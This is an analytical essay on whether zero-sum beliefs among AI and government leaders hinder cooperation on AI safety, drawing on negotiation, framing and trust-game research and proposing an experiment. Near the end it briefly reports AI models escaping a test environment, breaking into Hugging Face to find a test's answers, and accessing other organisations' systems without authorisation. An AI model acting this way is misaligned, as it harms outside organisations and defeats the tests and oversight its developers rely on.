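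Chinoy and colleagues also used answers from 72 countries to a World Values Survey question about whether people get rich only at others' expense. People who grew up during faster economic growth gave less zero-sum answers. Someone whose country grew by 8 per cent a year during her first 20 years would score about 0.02 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than a compatriot who grew up with 2 per cent growth. Because the estimate compares people within the same country, it doesn't show that China's AI founders, who grew up in a boom, see the world as less zero-sum than their American rivals do.

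All these correlations are weak guides to any one person. Chinoy and colleagues could explain only about 17 per cent of the differences between people, even after accounting for education, party, race, current income and three generations of mobility. Several heads of large American technology companies are immigrants, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sundar Pichai of Google, but a randomly chosen immigrant would still have a higher zero-sum score than an otherwise similar American with no recent immigrant ancestors about 44 per cent of the time.

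Family history may be more useful for deciding how to talk to someone. Sahil Chinoy told the American Economic Association, "There are reasons that people adopt this worldview," and recommended empathy rather than dismissing it as irrational. If a counterpart's family lost everything to a foreign power, it would help the negotiator to remember that the belief was once accurate.

### Age and generation

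Older people think in less zero-sum terms on average. Vazquez-Olivieri and Kricheli-Katz (2025), in *Zero-Sum Beliefs Across Age and Generations*, report four experiments with 2,473 people. In the first, 337 people aged 18 to 30 averaged 4.39 on the seven-point Belief in a Zero-Sum Game scale, and 331 people aged 65 to 80 averaged 3.52, a large difference of almost 0.9 standard deviations. The older group was 97 per cent white and the younger group 64 per cent, but the racial differences in zero-sum beliefs that Chinoy and colleagues found are far too small to explain the gap.

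The gap was smaller when participants judged a particular situation. They read about a company that judges employees against expectations rather than against each other, so everyone could earn a bonus. Asked how zero-sum this system was, younger people rated it 3.85 out of 7 and older people 3.53, a gap of less than 0.2 of a standard deviation. In the second experiment, the gap on a similar question was about 0.4 of a standard deviation, compared with about 0.7 for general beliefs. A leader's view of an AI rival is also a judgement about a particular situation, so the smaller gap is probably the better guide.

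Scarcity seems to explain part of the age gap. Young people with a net worth of at least $100,000 averaged 3.57 on the general scale, about the same as older people, while poorer young people averaged about 4.5. Declining mental sharpness doesn't seem to explain the gap. In the second experiment, older people were slower at a test of attention and mental flexibility, but their speed didn't predict their zero-sum beliefs.

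Young and old people also belong to different generations, so the researchers compared World Values Survey answers from two periods about two decades apart, covering 207,171 people. They found that people become less zero-sum as they age, and that today's young people are more zero-sum than earlier generations were. Boaz Keysar, a member of the team, told UChicago News that they have no real explanation for the second finding. Chinoy and colleagues suggest that younger Americans grew up with less evidence that everybody can gain, because incomes in the poorer half of America have grown much more slowly since 1970.

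Age predicts a particular leader's beliefs no more reliably than ancestry does. Xi Jinping is 73 and Trump is 80, so both should be less zero-sum than the average voter. Yet Chinoy and colleagues describe Trump's rhetoric as "very zero-sum" and give his treatment of China as an example.

### Misjudging what rivals believe

A leader who doesn't hold zero-sum beliefs may still refuse to cooperate if she thinks her rival does. This is a second-order belief, a belief about what somebody else believes. Yang, Liu and Chen (2025), in *Second-Order Zero-Sum Misbeliefs*, ran 12 studies with 2,615 people and found that participants consistently overestimated how zero-sum other people's beliefs are.

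Yang and colleagues found the overestimate with implicit measures as well as direct questions. People find it harder to control how they come across on implicit measures, so the overestimate is less likely to come from participants hiding their own zero-sum beliefs to seem nice.

The proposed mechanism is abstraction. When people think of others in abstract terms, they tend to picture purely self-interested agents and to assume that such agents see life as a contest. An American executive who thinks about "our Chinese competitors" is thinking abstractly. If she pictures a particular engineer in Hangzhou who worries about the same model failures as her staff, she may more easily imagine him welcoming a warning.

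In three of the studies, people who overestimated others' zero-sum beliefs cooperated less, both in abstract games and in more everyday settings. The overestimate can therefore prevent an agreement that both sides would have liked.

The closest evidence about elites comes from climate policy. *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs* draws on six surveys of the public, political elites and intellectual elites in the United States and China. All these groups underestimated how many other people held pro-climate views. They also showed egocentric bias, tending to assume that others think as they do. Experience in politics evidently doesn't prevent people from misreading others, although misjudging climate opinions isn't the same as misjudging zero-sum beliefs.

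Egocentric bias and the error that Yang and colleagues found would both lead a leader with zero-sum beliefs to think that her rival shares them. If she doesn't hold those beliefs, egocentric bias would lead her to think that her rival doesn't either, while the other error would still lead her to think that the rival does. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

### The security dilemma

Misjudgments become more dangerous when each side has to guess the other's intentions from its preparations. Jervis analysed this problem as the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe. Suppose a government buys missiles because it fears an attack. Its neighbour sees the missiles but doesn't know why they were bought, so it buys missiles too, and the first government concludes that it was right to worry.

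Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI meets the second condition. A data centre that a company builds in case a rival pulls ahead looks the same as one it builds to pull ahead itself. The company can also use the same computers to test a model for dangerous behaviour or to train a more powerful one.

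A calculation shows how second-order errors can worsen the dilemma. In the stag hunt worked out earlier, a player with no zero-sum belief holds back if she thinks her rival is at least 67 per cent likely to do the same. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fifth of leaders hold zero-sum beliefs strong enough to make them race whatever happens, and that the others race one time in ten because of outside pressure. The chance that a rival will hold back is then 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent, so a well-informed player would also hold back.

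Suppose that two leaders without the belief each think that 40 per cent of leaders hold it. Each puts the chance of restraint at 0.6 × 0.9, or 54 per cent, and races. Each then sees the other racing and, by Bayes' rule, raises her estimate that the other is a zero-sum thinker from 40 to 87 per cent. Both have reasoned correctly, but because they started from a mistaken estimate, each now wrongly thinks the other is very likely a zero-sum thinker.

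Ordinary precautions can start the same process, even if neither side holds a zero-sum belief at the start. The American government restricts exports of advanced chips partly to keep them out of Chinese weapons. An official in Beijing could easily see the restrictions as an attempt to keep China poor and respond by subsidising Chinese chips. An official in Washington could then take the subsidies as proof that China wants to dominate the industry.

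### What could be acting on AI leaders

Each of these causes has a plausible counterpart in the AI industry, but the connections are inferences that nobody has tested on the industry's leaders.

Scarcity is the most obvious possible cause of zero-sum beliefs. Wei's (2022) dissertation on zero-sum thinking examined the role of rivalry and renewability. A resource is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others, and renewable if the supply recovers. Advanced chips are rival this year, but factories will make more next year. Star researchers are also rival, since each can work for only one laboratory at a time. A safety finding isn't rival, since the laboratory that shares it still has it. An executive who spends her week competing for chips and researchers may carry the same attitude into a meeting about safety findings. The correlations between Chinoy and colleagues' four statements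 make this plausible, but they don't show that a belief about one subject spreads to another.

Chinese executives face both scarcity and threat, because a rival government has restricted their supply of chips. If Davidai and Tepper are right that the two have a stronger effect in combination, these restrictions should be a particularly strong source of zero-sum belief. That belief would be fairly accurate about chips, though it might be wrong about accidents.

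Rankings could also contribute to zero-sum beliefs. In their second experiment, Vazquez-Olivieri and Kricheli-Katz randomly assigned 416 people to read about a company that either rated its employees against expectations or ranked them against each other. Asked how zero-sum the system was, younger people gave the rating system 4.50 out of 7 and the ranking system 5.89. Older people gave them 3.71 and 5.68. The participants were right to see a difference, because everybody can get a good rating but only one person can come first.

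AI benchmarks work like the first company and leaderboards like the second. Two laboratories can both raise their scores on a maths test, but they can't both rank first. A chief executive who follows the rankings will see every improvement by a rival as a loss, even when her own model has also improved. A safety leaderboard would have the same effect, so a contest meant to make every model safer could give her a reason to resent a rival's safer model.

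Investors could strengthen or weaken an executive's zero-sum beliefs. They raise the stakes and invite comparisons with richer competitors, and both tend to strengthen such beliefs. But she must also explain her decisions to them, and in experiments, having to explain themselves weakened negotiators' zero-sum beliefs. The effect probably depends largely on what investors ask. An executive has to think through the shared benefits of a joint safety test if her board asks how it would affect the risk of an accident, but not if the board asks only about market share.

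Leaders also have reasons to adopt the belief that suits them. If Davidai and Ongis's pattern extends to countries, officials in the leading country should see the challenger's progress as a loss, while officials in the challenger should see the leading country's dominance as holding them back. Each side could then accuse the other of zero-sum thinking and be partly right.

The belief should be weaker in AI leaders because they are mostly rich and well educated, and they employ people whose job is to think about long-term effects. They may well have a weaker general zero-sum mindset than the average student, but we could infer little from that about how they see one particular rival.

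### The race narrative

The idea of an AI race may produce zero-sum beliefs. In 2018, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race for strategic advantage could help start one, and a 2026 Cambridge anthology also describes the race narrative as self-fulfilling.

Davidai and Tepper point out that people can readily picture a zero-sum relationship as a seesaw or a pair of scales, whereas mutual gain has no such simple image. They suggest that zero-sum ideas may therefore spread more easily through conversation, the media and politics. A race is also easy to picture, and it has one winner. The slogan "We must beat China" is easier to convey than an explanation of why America might benefit if Chinese laboratories had better safety tests.

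The narrative can also change what leaders think their rivals believe. A president might call AI a race only to win support for new data centres. Officials in Beijing hear the speech, can't be sure it is a tactic, and think it more likely that he means it. They speed up their own programme as a precaution, and he can then point to that programme as evidence of a race. This process can start without anyone holding a zero-sum belief, and may lead people on both sides to adopt one.

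But companies would compete for customers, and governments for military advantage, even if nobody had ever used the word "race". Talk of a race might be a result of the competition and contribute little to it. Researchers could test part of this account by giving two groups of officials the same news about a rival's model, using race language for only one group, and asking both how zero-sum they think the rival's leaders' views are. A difference would show that the language affects second-order beliefs, but not how much it has affected events.

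### Beliefs that follow the incentives

Decision-makers might say that their zero-sum beliefs come from their situation rather than their psychology, and will change when the situation does. A chief executive might believe that her rival's gains hurt her company because last month the rival won a contract that would have paid for a tenth of her staff. A minister might point to intelligence reports about what the other side plans to do with its models.

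People can also make the opposite mistake and see zero-sum situations as good for everyone. Schubert's *Positive sum-bias* describes this tendency and gives grade inflation as an example. Employers use grades to compare students, so raising one student's grade takes away some of the others' advantage, even though it seems to harm nobody. An official who assures colleagues that every country will gain from every advance in AI may be making the same mistake about military power.

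The cause of a belief also doesn't settle whether it is true. Someone who came to see AI as a zero-sum contest because she was frightened might still be right, even if someone else reached the opposite conclusion after long study. Evidence about causes therefore can't replace an estimate of how much the two sides' interests conflict.

It can help to check whether a belief changes with the facts. In Roberts and Davidai's studies, reassuring people about their own side's strengths removed the asymmetry, even though it didn't change what the rival gained. For those people, at least, incentives weren't the whole explanation. Researchers could try something similar with leaders by asking the same executive about different kinds of gain. If incentives explain her belief, she should see a contract that only one company can win as strongly zero-sum, a growing market as less so, and a rival's fix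 for a dangerous flaw as hardly zero-sum at all. If she sees all three as equally zero-sum, her incentives are a poor explanation, unless her company's main selling point is that its rivals' models are unsafe.

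## Test whether the belief reduces cooperation

To test whether zero-sum beliefs make people less cooperative, researchers would ideally strengthen the belief in one randomly chosen group, change nothing else, and compare that group's behavior with a control group's. This is hard to do, and Davidai and Tepper note that many researchers have instead measured the belief and looked at what correlates with it. The experiments closest to the ideal used students, employees and online volunteers.

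### The fixed pie

The oldest evidence comes from research on negotiation. Many negotiators assume that the total value of a deal is fixed, so any gain for the other side must come out of their own share. Max Bazerman and Margaret Neale described this assumption in 1983. The invented example below shows the difference between two mistakes it can cause.

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, are negotiating a joint safety test. They have to agree on how much notice each company gets, how long the results stay secret, and which outside institute runs the test. The table shows how many points each outcome is worth to each company.

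| Issue | Outcome | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | A's terms | 8 | 0 |
| Notice | B's terms | 0 | 4 |
| Secrecy | A's terms | 4 | 0 |
| Secrecy | B's terms | 0 | 8 |
| Institute | First institute | 3 | 3 |
| Institute | Second institute | 0 | 0 |

If the companies meet halfway on notice and secrecy, each gets 6 points. If A gets its way on notice and B gets its way on secrecy, each gets 8. A negotiator for A who wrongly assumes that both issues matter as much to B as to A won't look for that trade. Both companies also want the first institute, but if each wrongly assumes that the other wants the second, they may agree to use the two in turn and get 1.5 points each instead of 3. A pair that makes both mistakes ends up with 7.5 points each when 11 were available.

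*Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) found that most negotiators start out expecting the other party's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Many realize this is wrong while they talk, usually within the first few minutes, and those who realize it early earn more. A substantial number never notice an interest they share completely with the other side. This mistake was unrelated to the first, so an executive who has learned to trade one issue against another may still fail to see that her rival wants the same institute she does.

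Thompson and Hastie's *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation* found the assumption in negotiators' numerical estimates, in their ratings, and in what they said while thinking aloud, so the finding doesn't depend on one way of asking. *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* (Thompson and Hrebec, 1996) reviewed 32 experiments on deals that leave both parties worse off than another deal they could have made, and concluded that such deals are pervasive. Executives make them too. When a negotiation teacher asked executives why they had missed profitable trades in a simulation, they said they hadn't known such trades were possible.

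These studies show that negotiators who make the assumption tend to get worse deals. They are weaker evidence that the assumption causes the worse deals, because they did not assign assumptions at random. A negotiator who asks good questions will learn what the other side wants and will also get a better deal, so asking good questions may explain both.

Students negotiating alone may also do worse than real delegations. *Team negotiation* (Thompson, Peterson and Brodt, 1996) found that when at least one side was a team, the parties exchanged more information, judged each other's interests more accurately and made more profit in total. Teams of friends did worse than teams of people who weren't friends. A company that sends its safety lead, a lawyer and a product manager might therefore do better than one that sends three colleagues who are friends.

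However, laboratory studies that begin with both parties negotiating don't measure whether zero-sum beliefs keep leaders from meeting at all. *The fear of conflict* presents evidence that people avoid situations they see as zero-sum, even when taking part could be valuable. If a minister turns down a meeting on AI accidents because she thinks China can only gain at her country's expense, she misses the few minutes of talks in which negotiators usually find out that they were wrong.

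### One game under two names

In 2004 the psychologists Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross published an experiment in which people played several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Some players were told it was called the Community Game and others that it was called the Wall Street Game, but the payoffs were the same. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023), which collects experiments of this kind, lists 48 players for this one and reports that cooperation was 34.6 percentage points higher in the Community Game. The psychologists also asked people who knew the players, including the instructors of a group of Israeli pilots, to predict who would cooperate. The predictions did not distinguish the cooperators from the other players, and the name had a much larger effect than the predictors expected.

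Later experiments found smaller effects. Ellingsen and colleagues found a difference of 18.5 points with 448 players in 2012, and Columbus and colleagues found 10.7 points with 204 players in 2020. De Haan and Van Veldhuizen compared "Community" with "Banker" among 52 players in 2015, and cooperation was 8.9 points lower under "Community". The average difference across the four experiments, weighted by number of players, is about 16 points, which is still large for a change of name. But studies that compared a loaded name with a neutral one found no significant effect, so we can't tell whether "Wall Street" discourages cooperation or "Community" encourages it.

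Effects are generally weaker in larger groups. The 2023 paper reports a new experiment with 188 people in groups of four. In each round, players had 20 points and could put any number into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally, so each point a player put in returned only 0.4 to that player but gave the group 1.6. Over ten rounds, people contributed more when the game was called "Community" than when it was called "Wall Street". When they contributed only once, the name made no clear difference.

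None of this shows directly that a zero-sum belief reduces cooperation, because a name can change several things at once. Ellingsen and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when one player moved first and the other could see the move before choosing. They concluded that names change what players expect of each other, not what they want. *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma* (2020) supports that conclusion, since framing had an effect in the prisoner's dilemma but none in the dictator game, where one player divides some money and doesn't need to guess what anyone else will do. The 2023 experiment fits that conclusion less well, because how much people cared about others' earnings predicted their contributions best under "Community", and the "Wall Street" players seemed to set such concerns aside.

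In the earlier stag hunt, p is the chance a player gives to her rival holding back, and w is her zero-sum belief. A player whose w is zero holds back if p is at least 0.67. If talk of a race lowers her p from 0.75 to 0.6, she will race, although she still doesn't think that her rival's gains hurt her. The name experiments are therefore better evidence that race talk can damage cooperation than that zero-sum beliefs can. They also suggest that the name of a set of talks deserves some thought. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* mentions a 1974 study in which people cooperated more when they thought the game represented "international negotiations" than "economic bargaining".

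### Helping a colleague

Workplace research is closer to the decision of whether to share a safety finding. Sirola and Pitesa (2017), in *Economic downturns undermine workplace helping by promoting a zero-sum construal of success*, studied whether bad economic news makes employees less helpful by making success look scarce. Helping includes sharing information, such as telling a colleague who has been away what she missed.

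The researchers began with survey answers from 59,694 people in 51 countries over 17 years, and found that people saw success as more zero-sum when their economy was doing badly. They then ran two experiments with employees of American organisations, one asking about an imaginary situation at work and the other using a standard questionnaire on helping. In both, employees led to think that the economy was performing poorly saw success as more zero-sum and were less inclined to help. In a final study, freelancers from 47 countries had a chance to give real help without knowing that the researchers were studying it. Those who thought their own economy was in a downturn held more zero-sum views and helped less.

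In all these cases, people had nothing apparent to lose by helping. That makes the result more striking, but also harder to apply to AI companies, which may lose sales if they warn a rival. The risk of losing sales could add to the effect of the belief, or it could be so large that the belief hardly matters.

Because the experiments randomised the economic news, they are good evidence that the news changed both the belief and the helping. They are weaker evidence that the change in belief caused the change in helping. Bad news might make people protective of their time as well as making success look scarce, and that protectiveness could be what stops them helping. Sirola and Pitesa checked whether bad mood explained the result and argue that it didn't, but they couldn't check every alternative.

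Other experiments have changed the belief more directly. Davidai and Tepper cite studies in which zero-sum beliefs about the workplace made people less willing to help their peers and more willing to undermine them, for example by speaking ill of a colleague. They also report that when people saw status as zero-sum, they gave less of the help that lets others succeed on their own, but no less of the help that keeps others dependent on the helper. A laboratory with this attitude might test a rival's model for a fee but refuse to explain how its tests work. Counting only joint tests would then miss the effect of the belief.

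### Trust games and a pandemic

The most direct measurements of the belief and of cooperation in the same people come from Andrews Fearon and colleagues. In one study, 199 British adults imagined that their group had received £100 and could put any of it into a pot shared with another group. The pot would grow by half and the two groups would split it. Keeping everything would leave their group with £100 and the other with nothing, while putting everything in would give each group £75. People with a strong zero-sum mindset chose options that created about 10 per cent less money in total than those chosen by people with a weak one. However, the choices were hypothetical, and the options that created more wealth also shared it more equally, so the choices might reflect a dislike of equal shares as much as a failure to see the gains.

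The researchers then used a trust game with a real prize. Each player got 100 tickets for a £100 raffle and could send some to a partner. The researchers tripled whatever the player sent. If the player sent 20, the partner received 60, kept 30 and returned 30. In the next round, the partner sent the player 20 tickets, which the researchers also tripled. The partner was in fact a computer program that always split fairly and matched the player's first move, so every player had the same opportunity.

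Among 599 British players, those with a stronger zero-sum mindset sent fewer tickets and finished with fewer. The standardised link between mindset and tickets sent was 0.12. If both follow a bell curve, the player with the stronger mindset in a randomly chosen pair will have sent fewer tickets about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no link.

The players' reasons are more informative than the size of the effect. Players with a stronger zero-sum mindset reported a stronger wish to win more tickets than their partner, but they didn't expect the partner to return a smaller share. This is consistent with the distinction between zero-sum belief and distrust, but the game couldn't rule out that these players simply preferred to be ahead.

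In a second version, with 419 Americans, the researchers measured players' zero-sum mindsets several days before the game, because answers given afterward may reflect what happened in it. The earlier score still predicted how many tickets players sent. For each extra point on the seven-point scale, players also guessed that the game could produce about 23 fewer tickets in total. They tended to guess low even when the researchers had told them the maximum. Stating the facts raised trust overall, but it didn't clearly help players with a strong zero-sum mindset more than others.

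At the end of the same experiment, each player could return some tickets to the partner or keep them all. Mindset measured days before didn't predict who would be selfish, but players who kept more for themselves had a stronger zero-sum mindset after the game than before it. They may have adopted the belief to justify what they had just done. A chief executive who withholds a finding because her lawyers are nervous could likewise persuade herself later that her rival deserved nothing, and a researcher who interviewed her afterwards would mistake that belief for her reason for withholding it.

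The arrival of Covid-19 was this research's best test of cooperation against a shared danger. The researchers had measured the zero-sum mindset and trust of several hundred Americans in July 2019, and they returned to them in March and April 2020. People with a stronger zero-sum mindset reported less trust in other people and in institutions such as courts, businesses and science, but the link was small. Each extra point of mindset went with at most 0.07 points less trust on a five-point scale, so two people at opposite ends of the mindset scale would differ by less than half a point. Andrews Fearon and Götz later found that the mindset predicts lower cooperation even when cooperation is a matter of life or death. A shared danger evidently doesn't cancel the belief, so fear of an AI catastrophe may not either.

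Beliefs about a particular conflict may matter more than the general mindset. In research on national conflicts cited by Davidai and Tepper, people who agreed with statements such as "Anything that happens that's good for Palestinians must be bad for Israelis" were less willing to support compromise. These are correlations, and years of violence could have produced both the belief and the reluctance to compromise.

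### Messages about an AI arms race

Fewer experiments are about AI itself. Those below tested whether a short message about rivalry changes support for cooperation, and none of them changed or measured zero-sum beliefs as such.

GovAI published the largest of these studies in 2019, so its figures are now mainly of historical interest. All 2,000 American respondents read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A quarter read nothing more, and the rest also read one of three short news articles. The first argued that America should invest heavily to stay ahead of China and quoted a senior official. The second warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war and quoted Elon Musk. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

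Respondents then rated their agreement with two statements: that the United States should invest more in military AI even if this made the race worse, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China even if this meant giving up some American advantages. Musk's warning reduced agreement with the first statement by 27 per cent, while the appeal to stay ahead of China had no clear effect on it. None of the articles clearly changed support for cooperation.

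The Musk result may be a fluke. The Hawking article carried the same warning about war and had no clear effect, although people may have reacted to the speaker or to the appeal to humanity. With three articles and two statements, there were six tests. If the articles had no effect and the tests were independent, at least one would still look significant about 26 per cent of the time.

Respondents' answers to the two statements were almost unrelated. GovAI's *Additional data analysis results* reports a correlation of −0.05 overall, and −0.12 among those who had read Musk's warning. If most Americans had thought they had to choose between beating China and working with it, those who favoured one policy should have opposed the other much more often. Many apparently wanted both, perhaps because they saw China as both a competitor and a partner.

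The other experiments are very small. In *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, 42 members of an online group connected with the forum LessWrong estimated the chances of four kinds of agreement between the United States and China in the next 100 years. About half of them first read a scenario in which they were the American president. In the scenario, China was about to hand control of its military to a rapidly improving AI, and the president's advisers unanimously recommended an immediate strike. Thirty-eight per cent of those who read it authorised the strike.

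| Agreement | Without the scenario | After the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| No use of AI to develop biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspection of laboratories and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| A mutual pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
| Most AI research in a jointly monitored project | 13% | 20% |

All four estimates were higher after the scenario, and a combined test gave a p-value of 0.040, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. But these estimates are forecasts, and someone can think an agreement is more likely because the danger is greater without wanting their own country to give anything up for it.

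Two similar experiments asked Americans for their own attitudes, and neither found a significant shift. One led 39 people through a series of questions about whom they would trust with sole control of a superintelligent AI, and most concluded they would trust nobody. The other gave 40 people the scenario about the strike on China. Support for cooperation was high from the start. Agreement that no single country should have sole control averaged above 6 on a seven-point scale, which left less than a point for it to rise.

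General support for cooperation also poorly predicted whether people would authorise the strike. In the second of these experiments, 90 per cent of conservatives and 20 per cent of liberals authorised it, although the two groups supported cooperation about equally. A survey of support for cooperation alone would have missed this difference.

### What forty people can show

A failure to find an effect is informative only if the experiment would probably have found one. Suppose researchers divide 40 people into two groups of 20 and compare their average answers. By chance alone, the difference between the groups will vary from one such experiment to the next. Measured in standard deviations of the answers, its standard error is

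√(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 0.32.

A difference usually counts as significant if it is at least about 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80 per cent chance of passing that threshold, the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.8 in all. With two groups of 20, the standard error is about 0.32 standard deviations, so the smallest effect they can reliably detect is 2.8 × 0.32, or about 0.9 standard deviations.

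That is roughly the gap in zero-sum beliefs that Vazquez-Olivieri and Kricheli-Katz found between people in their twenties and people over 65. Few two-minute messages could change anybody that much. If a message had a true effect of a respectable 0.3 standard deviations, an experiment of this size would miss it about 85 per cent of the time. Researchers would need about 175 people in each group to detect it reliably. The null results with 39 and 40 people are therefore weak evidence that the messages had no effect. The positive result with 42 people should be treated with the same caution, because only a large difference can reach significance in a small experiment, and many of those differences are exaggerated.

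GovAI's experiment was much better at detecting small effects. With about 500 people in each group, 13 per cent of whom gave no answer, it could reliably detect effects as small as about 0.19 standard deviations. It found no shift in support for cooperation, which is evidence that a short article had little effect on the American public at the time.

None of the studies described here measured zero-sum beliefs in leaders of AI companies or governments and then tracked the safety commitments those leaders made. Lin and Ralston tested a non-zero-sum message on American policymakers, but they measured how threatening a Chinese infrastructure programme seemed. Davidai and Tepper suggest that zero-sum beliefs among key decision-makers could block policies that would help some people and harm nobody, but this prediction still needs testing. Effects found in ordinary people probably run in the same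 direction among ministers, but may be larger or smaller.

### A study that could settle it

Researchers couldn't settle the question by studying only the top leaders, because there are too few of them. Suppose researchers could measure the beliefs of six chief executives, and three of the six then refused to sign a safety agreement. The most convincing result would be that those three held the strongest zero-sum beliefs. But there are 20 ways to pick three people out of six, so this would happen by chance one time in 20 even if beliefs had no effect.

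A better sample would be about 400 people who advise on or approve what AI organisations disclose, such as heads of safety, security, policy and legal teams, along with officials who do similar work in government. Researchers should recruit them from staff lists and report how many people refused. The 1,386 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* would be easy to find, but they have already declared support for an international effort.

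The test should measure a choice that has real consequences. An industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum could supply real flaws that each participant's organisation has already cleared for publication. The participant would decide whether a named rival receives nothing, a general warning or the full method a month before publication, and the industry body would carry out the decision. Lawyers would approve all three options beforehand, so nobody could refuse to share on legal grounds.

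Two weeks earlier, participants would answer the eight items proposed above about that rival, along with questions about distrust, threat and the wish to be ahead. Just before the decision, the researchers would randomly give them one of two accounts of the same length. One would describe an industry in which an accident at one company drove customers away from all of them. The other would describe an industry in which the company's customers moved to its competitors after an accident. Both accounts would be true, so the researchers wouldn't have to deceive anyone. Participants would then answer the questions again, so the researchers could check whether the account had changed the zero-sum belief but not the other attitudes.

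The rival's behaviour also has to be the same for every participant. Participants would learn that the rival had already sent one of its own findings in full. This copies the version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the name had no effect, because the second player already knew the first player's move. It also removes most of the reason for distrust, since the rival has already done its part.

An account of another industry might reasonably change somebody's estimate of what a warning would cost her company. Half of each group would therefore also receive an independent forecast of how the disclosure would affect both companies' sales, to separate such a judgement from a belief that goes beyond the facts. If the accounts still changed the choices of people who had the forecast, those people would be acting on more than the predicted sales. The trust game gives some reason to expect this,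 because players with a strong zero-sum mindset guessed low even when they knew the maximum. Detecting a difference between those with and without the forecast would take a larger sample, since the two halves of each group would contain only 100 people.

Each participant could decide how much to share with each of three rivals. If she shared less with the rival she saw in the most zero-sum terms, her personality and her employer's rules couldn't explain the difference, because they would be the same in all three cases. Her distrust of that particular rival could still explain it, so the questionnaire has to measure distrust separately.

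The researchers should state in advance what result would count against the hypothesis. With 200 people in each main group, and about half of them sharing the full method, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 10 percentage points either way. If the accounts moved the belief by a full point on the seven-point scale and the two groups still shared equally often, it would be very unlikely that a change in belief of that size affects sharing by more than 10 points. That result would count against the hypothesis for decisions of this kind. If the accounts failed to move the belief, the experiment would not have tested the hypothesis.

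The researchers would also track what the participants' organisations shared and which agreements they signed over the next year. The belief might change individual choices in the exercise even though organisations full of believers shared as much as the rest. In that case, boards, lawyers and regulators would be making the decisions, and changing a safety lead's mind would achieve little.

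## Compare the belief with what AI companies have done

Until someone runs such a study, the best available test is how AI companies have treated one another. But companies act for several reasons at once, and an observer who expects zero-sum thinking can see it in almost any refusal. It therefore helps to work out what the hypothesis predicts before looking at the record.

A chief executive who sees every gain for a rival as her own company's loss would probably share safety findings only when she had to, and would guard most closely the ones that would improve a rival's product. She would probably also refuse to let rivals test her models.

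A leader's attitude to slowing down is more revealing, but only if every rival offers to slow down equally and an inspector can confirm that they have. Most leaders would refuse to slow down alone, because their customers could leave while their rivals carried on. This first-mover problem exists in any prisoner's dilemma, whatever the players believe about each other's gains. If the slowdown were equal and verified, a leader who was only afraid of going first would accept, and so would one who only distrusted her rivals. A leader with a strong zero-sum belief would see no benefit, because the deal would do as much for her rivals as for her own company.

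A decision-maker with zero-sum beliefs might still accept a slowdown that affected companies unequally. A company in the lead may like a pause that applies to every company because it preserves the lead, and a company that is behind may like a rule that binds only the most advanced models. Praising a slowdown is therefore weak evidence against zero-sum belief, and giving something up for one is better evidence.

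### Sharing findings and opening models

Members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange jailbreaks and security vulnerabilities, which a leader with an extreme zero-sum belief would not do. But members give up little by sharing them. A company that learns about a jailbreak can block it, but it doesn't learn how to build a more capable model. A leader who thought she lost only a tenth of whatever a rival earned could easily decide that a safer industry was worth the loss. The exchanges are also private, so outsiders can't tell who contributes and who only takes. A better test would be whether a member ever shares expensive research that it could have used as a selling point.

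The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in 2025 fit the hypothesis less well. Each company used its own tests for misaligned behaviour, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published the results that August. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 was aligned as well as its own models or better, but that two other OpenAI models were more likely to help with misuse. A chief executive who resented a rival's good reputation would be unlikely to have published the finding about o3.

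In the same month, *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, but would still allow access for safety evaluations. Anthropic was apparently treating OpenAI as a competitor in one activity and a partner in another. Neither company gave up much by taking part in the cross-tests, however. The tests covered models already on sale, and both companies could present themselves as responsible.

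Companies have also made some of their failures public. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists later disclosures by Meta and by Anthropic, which reported four cases of Claude models accessing other organisations' systems without authorisation.

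Rivals can learn from such disclosures for free. But OpenAI had little choice about disclosing, because Hugging Face had detected the break-in itself and told the police before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. The reaction of Amodei, who runs OpenAI's main competitor, is more informative. He wrote that it would be a mistake to dismiss the incident as one company's failure, and that every frontier company should act as if it had happened to them. A zero-sum thinker would have taken advantage of the incident and blamed it on OpenAI's carelessness. But Amodei also had a selfish reason to be gracious, since his own company had had similar though less severe incidents.

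The most intrusive form of checking began that autumn. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

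Outside evaluators avoid the main zero-sum objection to shared checking, which is that a competitor sees a company's weaknesses. Companies could therefore welcome them and still be unwilling to help each other. But METR now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, and its staff will inevitably learn things at one company that would be useful to the other. A leader preoccupied with her rival's gains would probably have insisted on separate evaluators. Still, she could plausibly have accepted METR because she feared another break-in or hoped to avoid stricter rules from Congress.

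### Safety promises that depend on rivals

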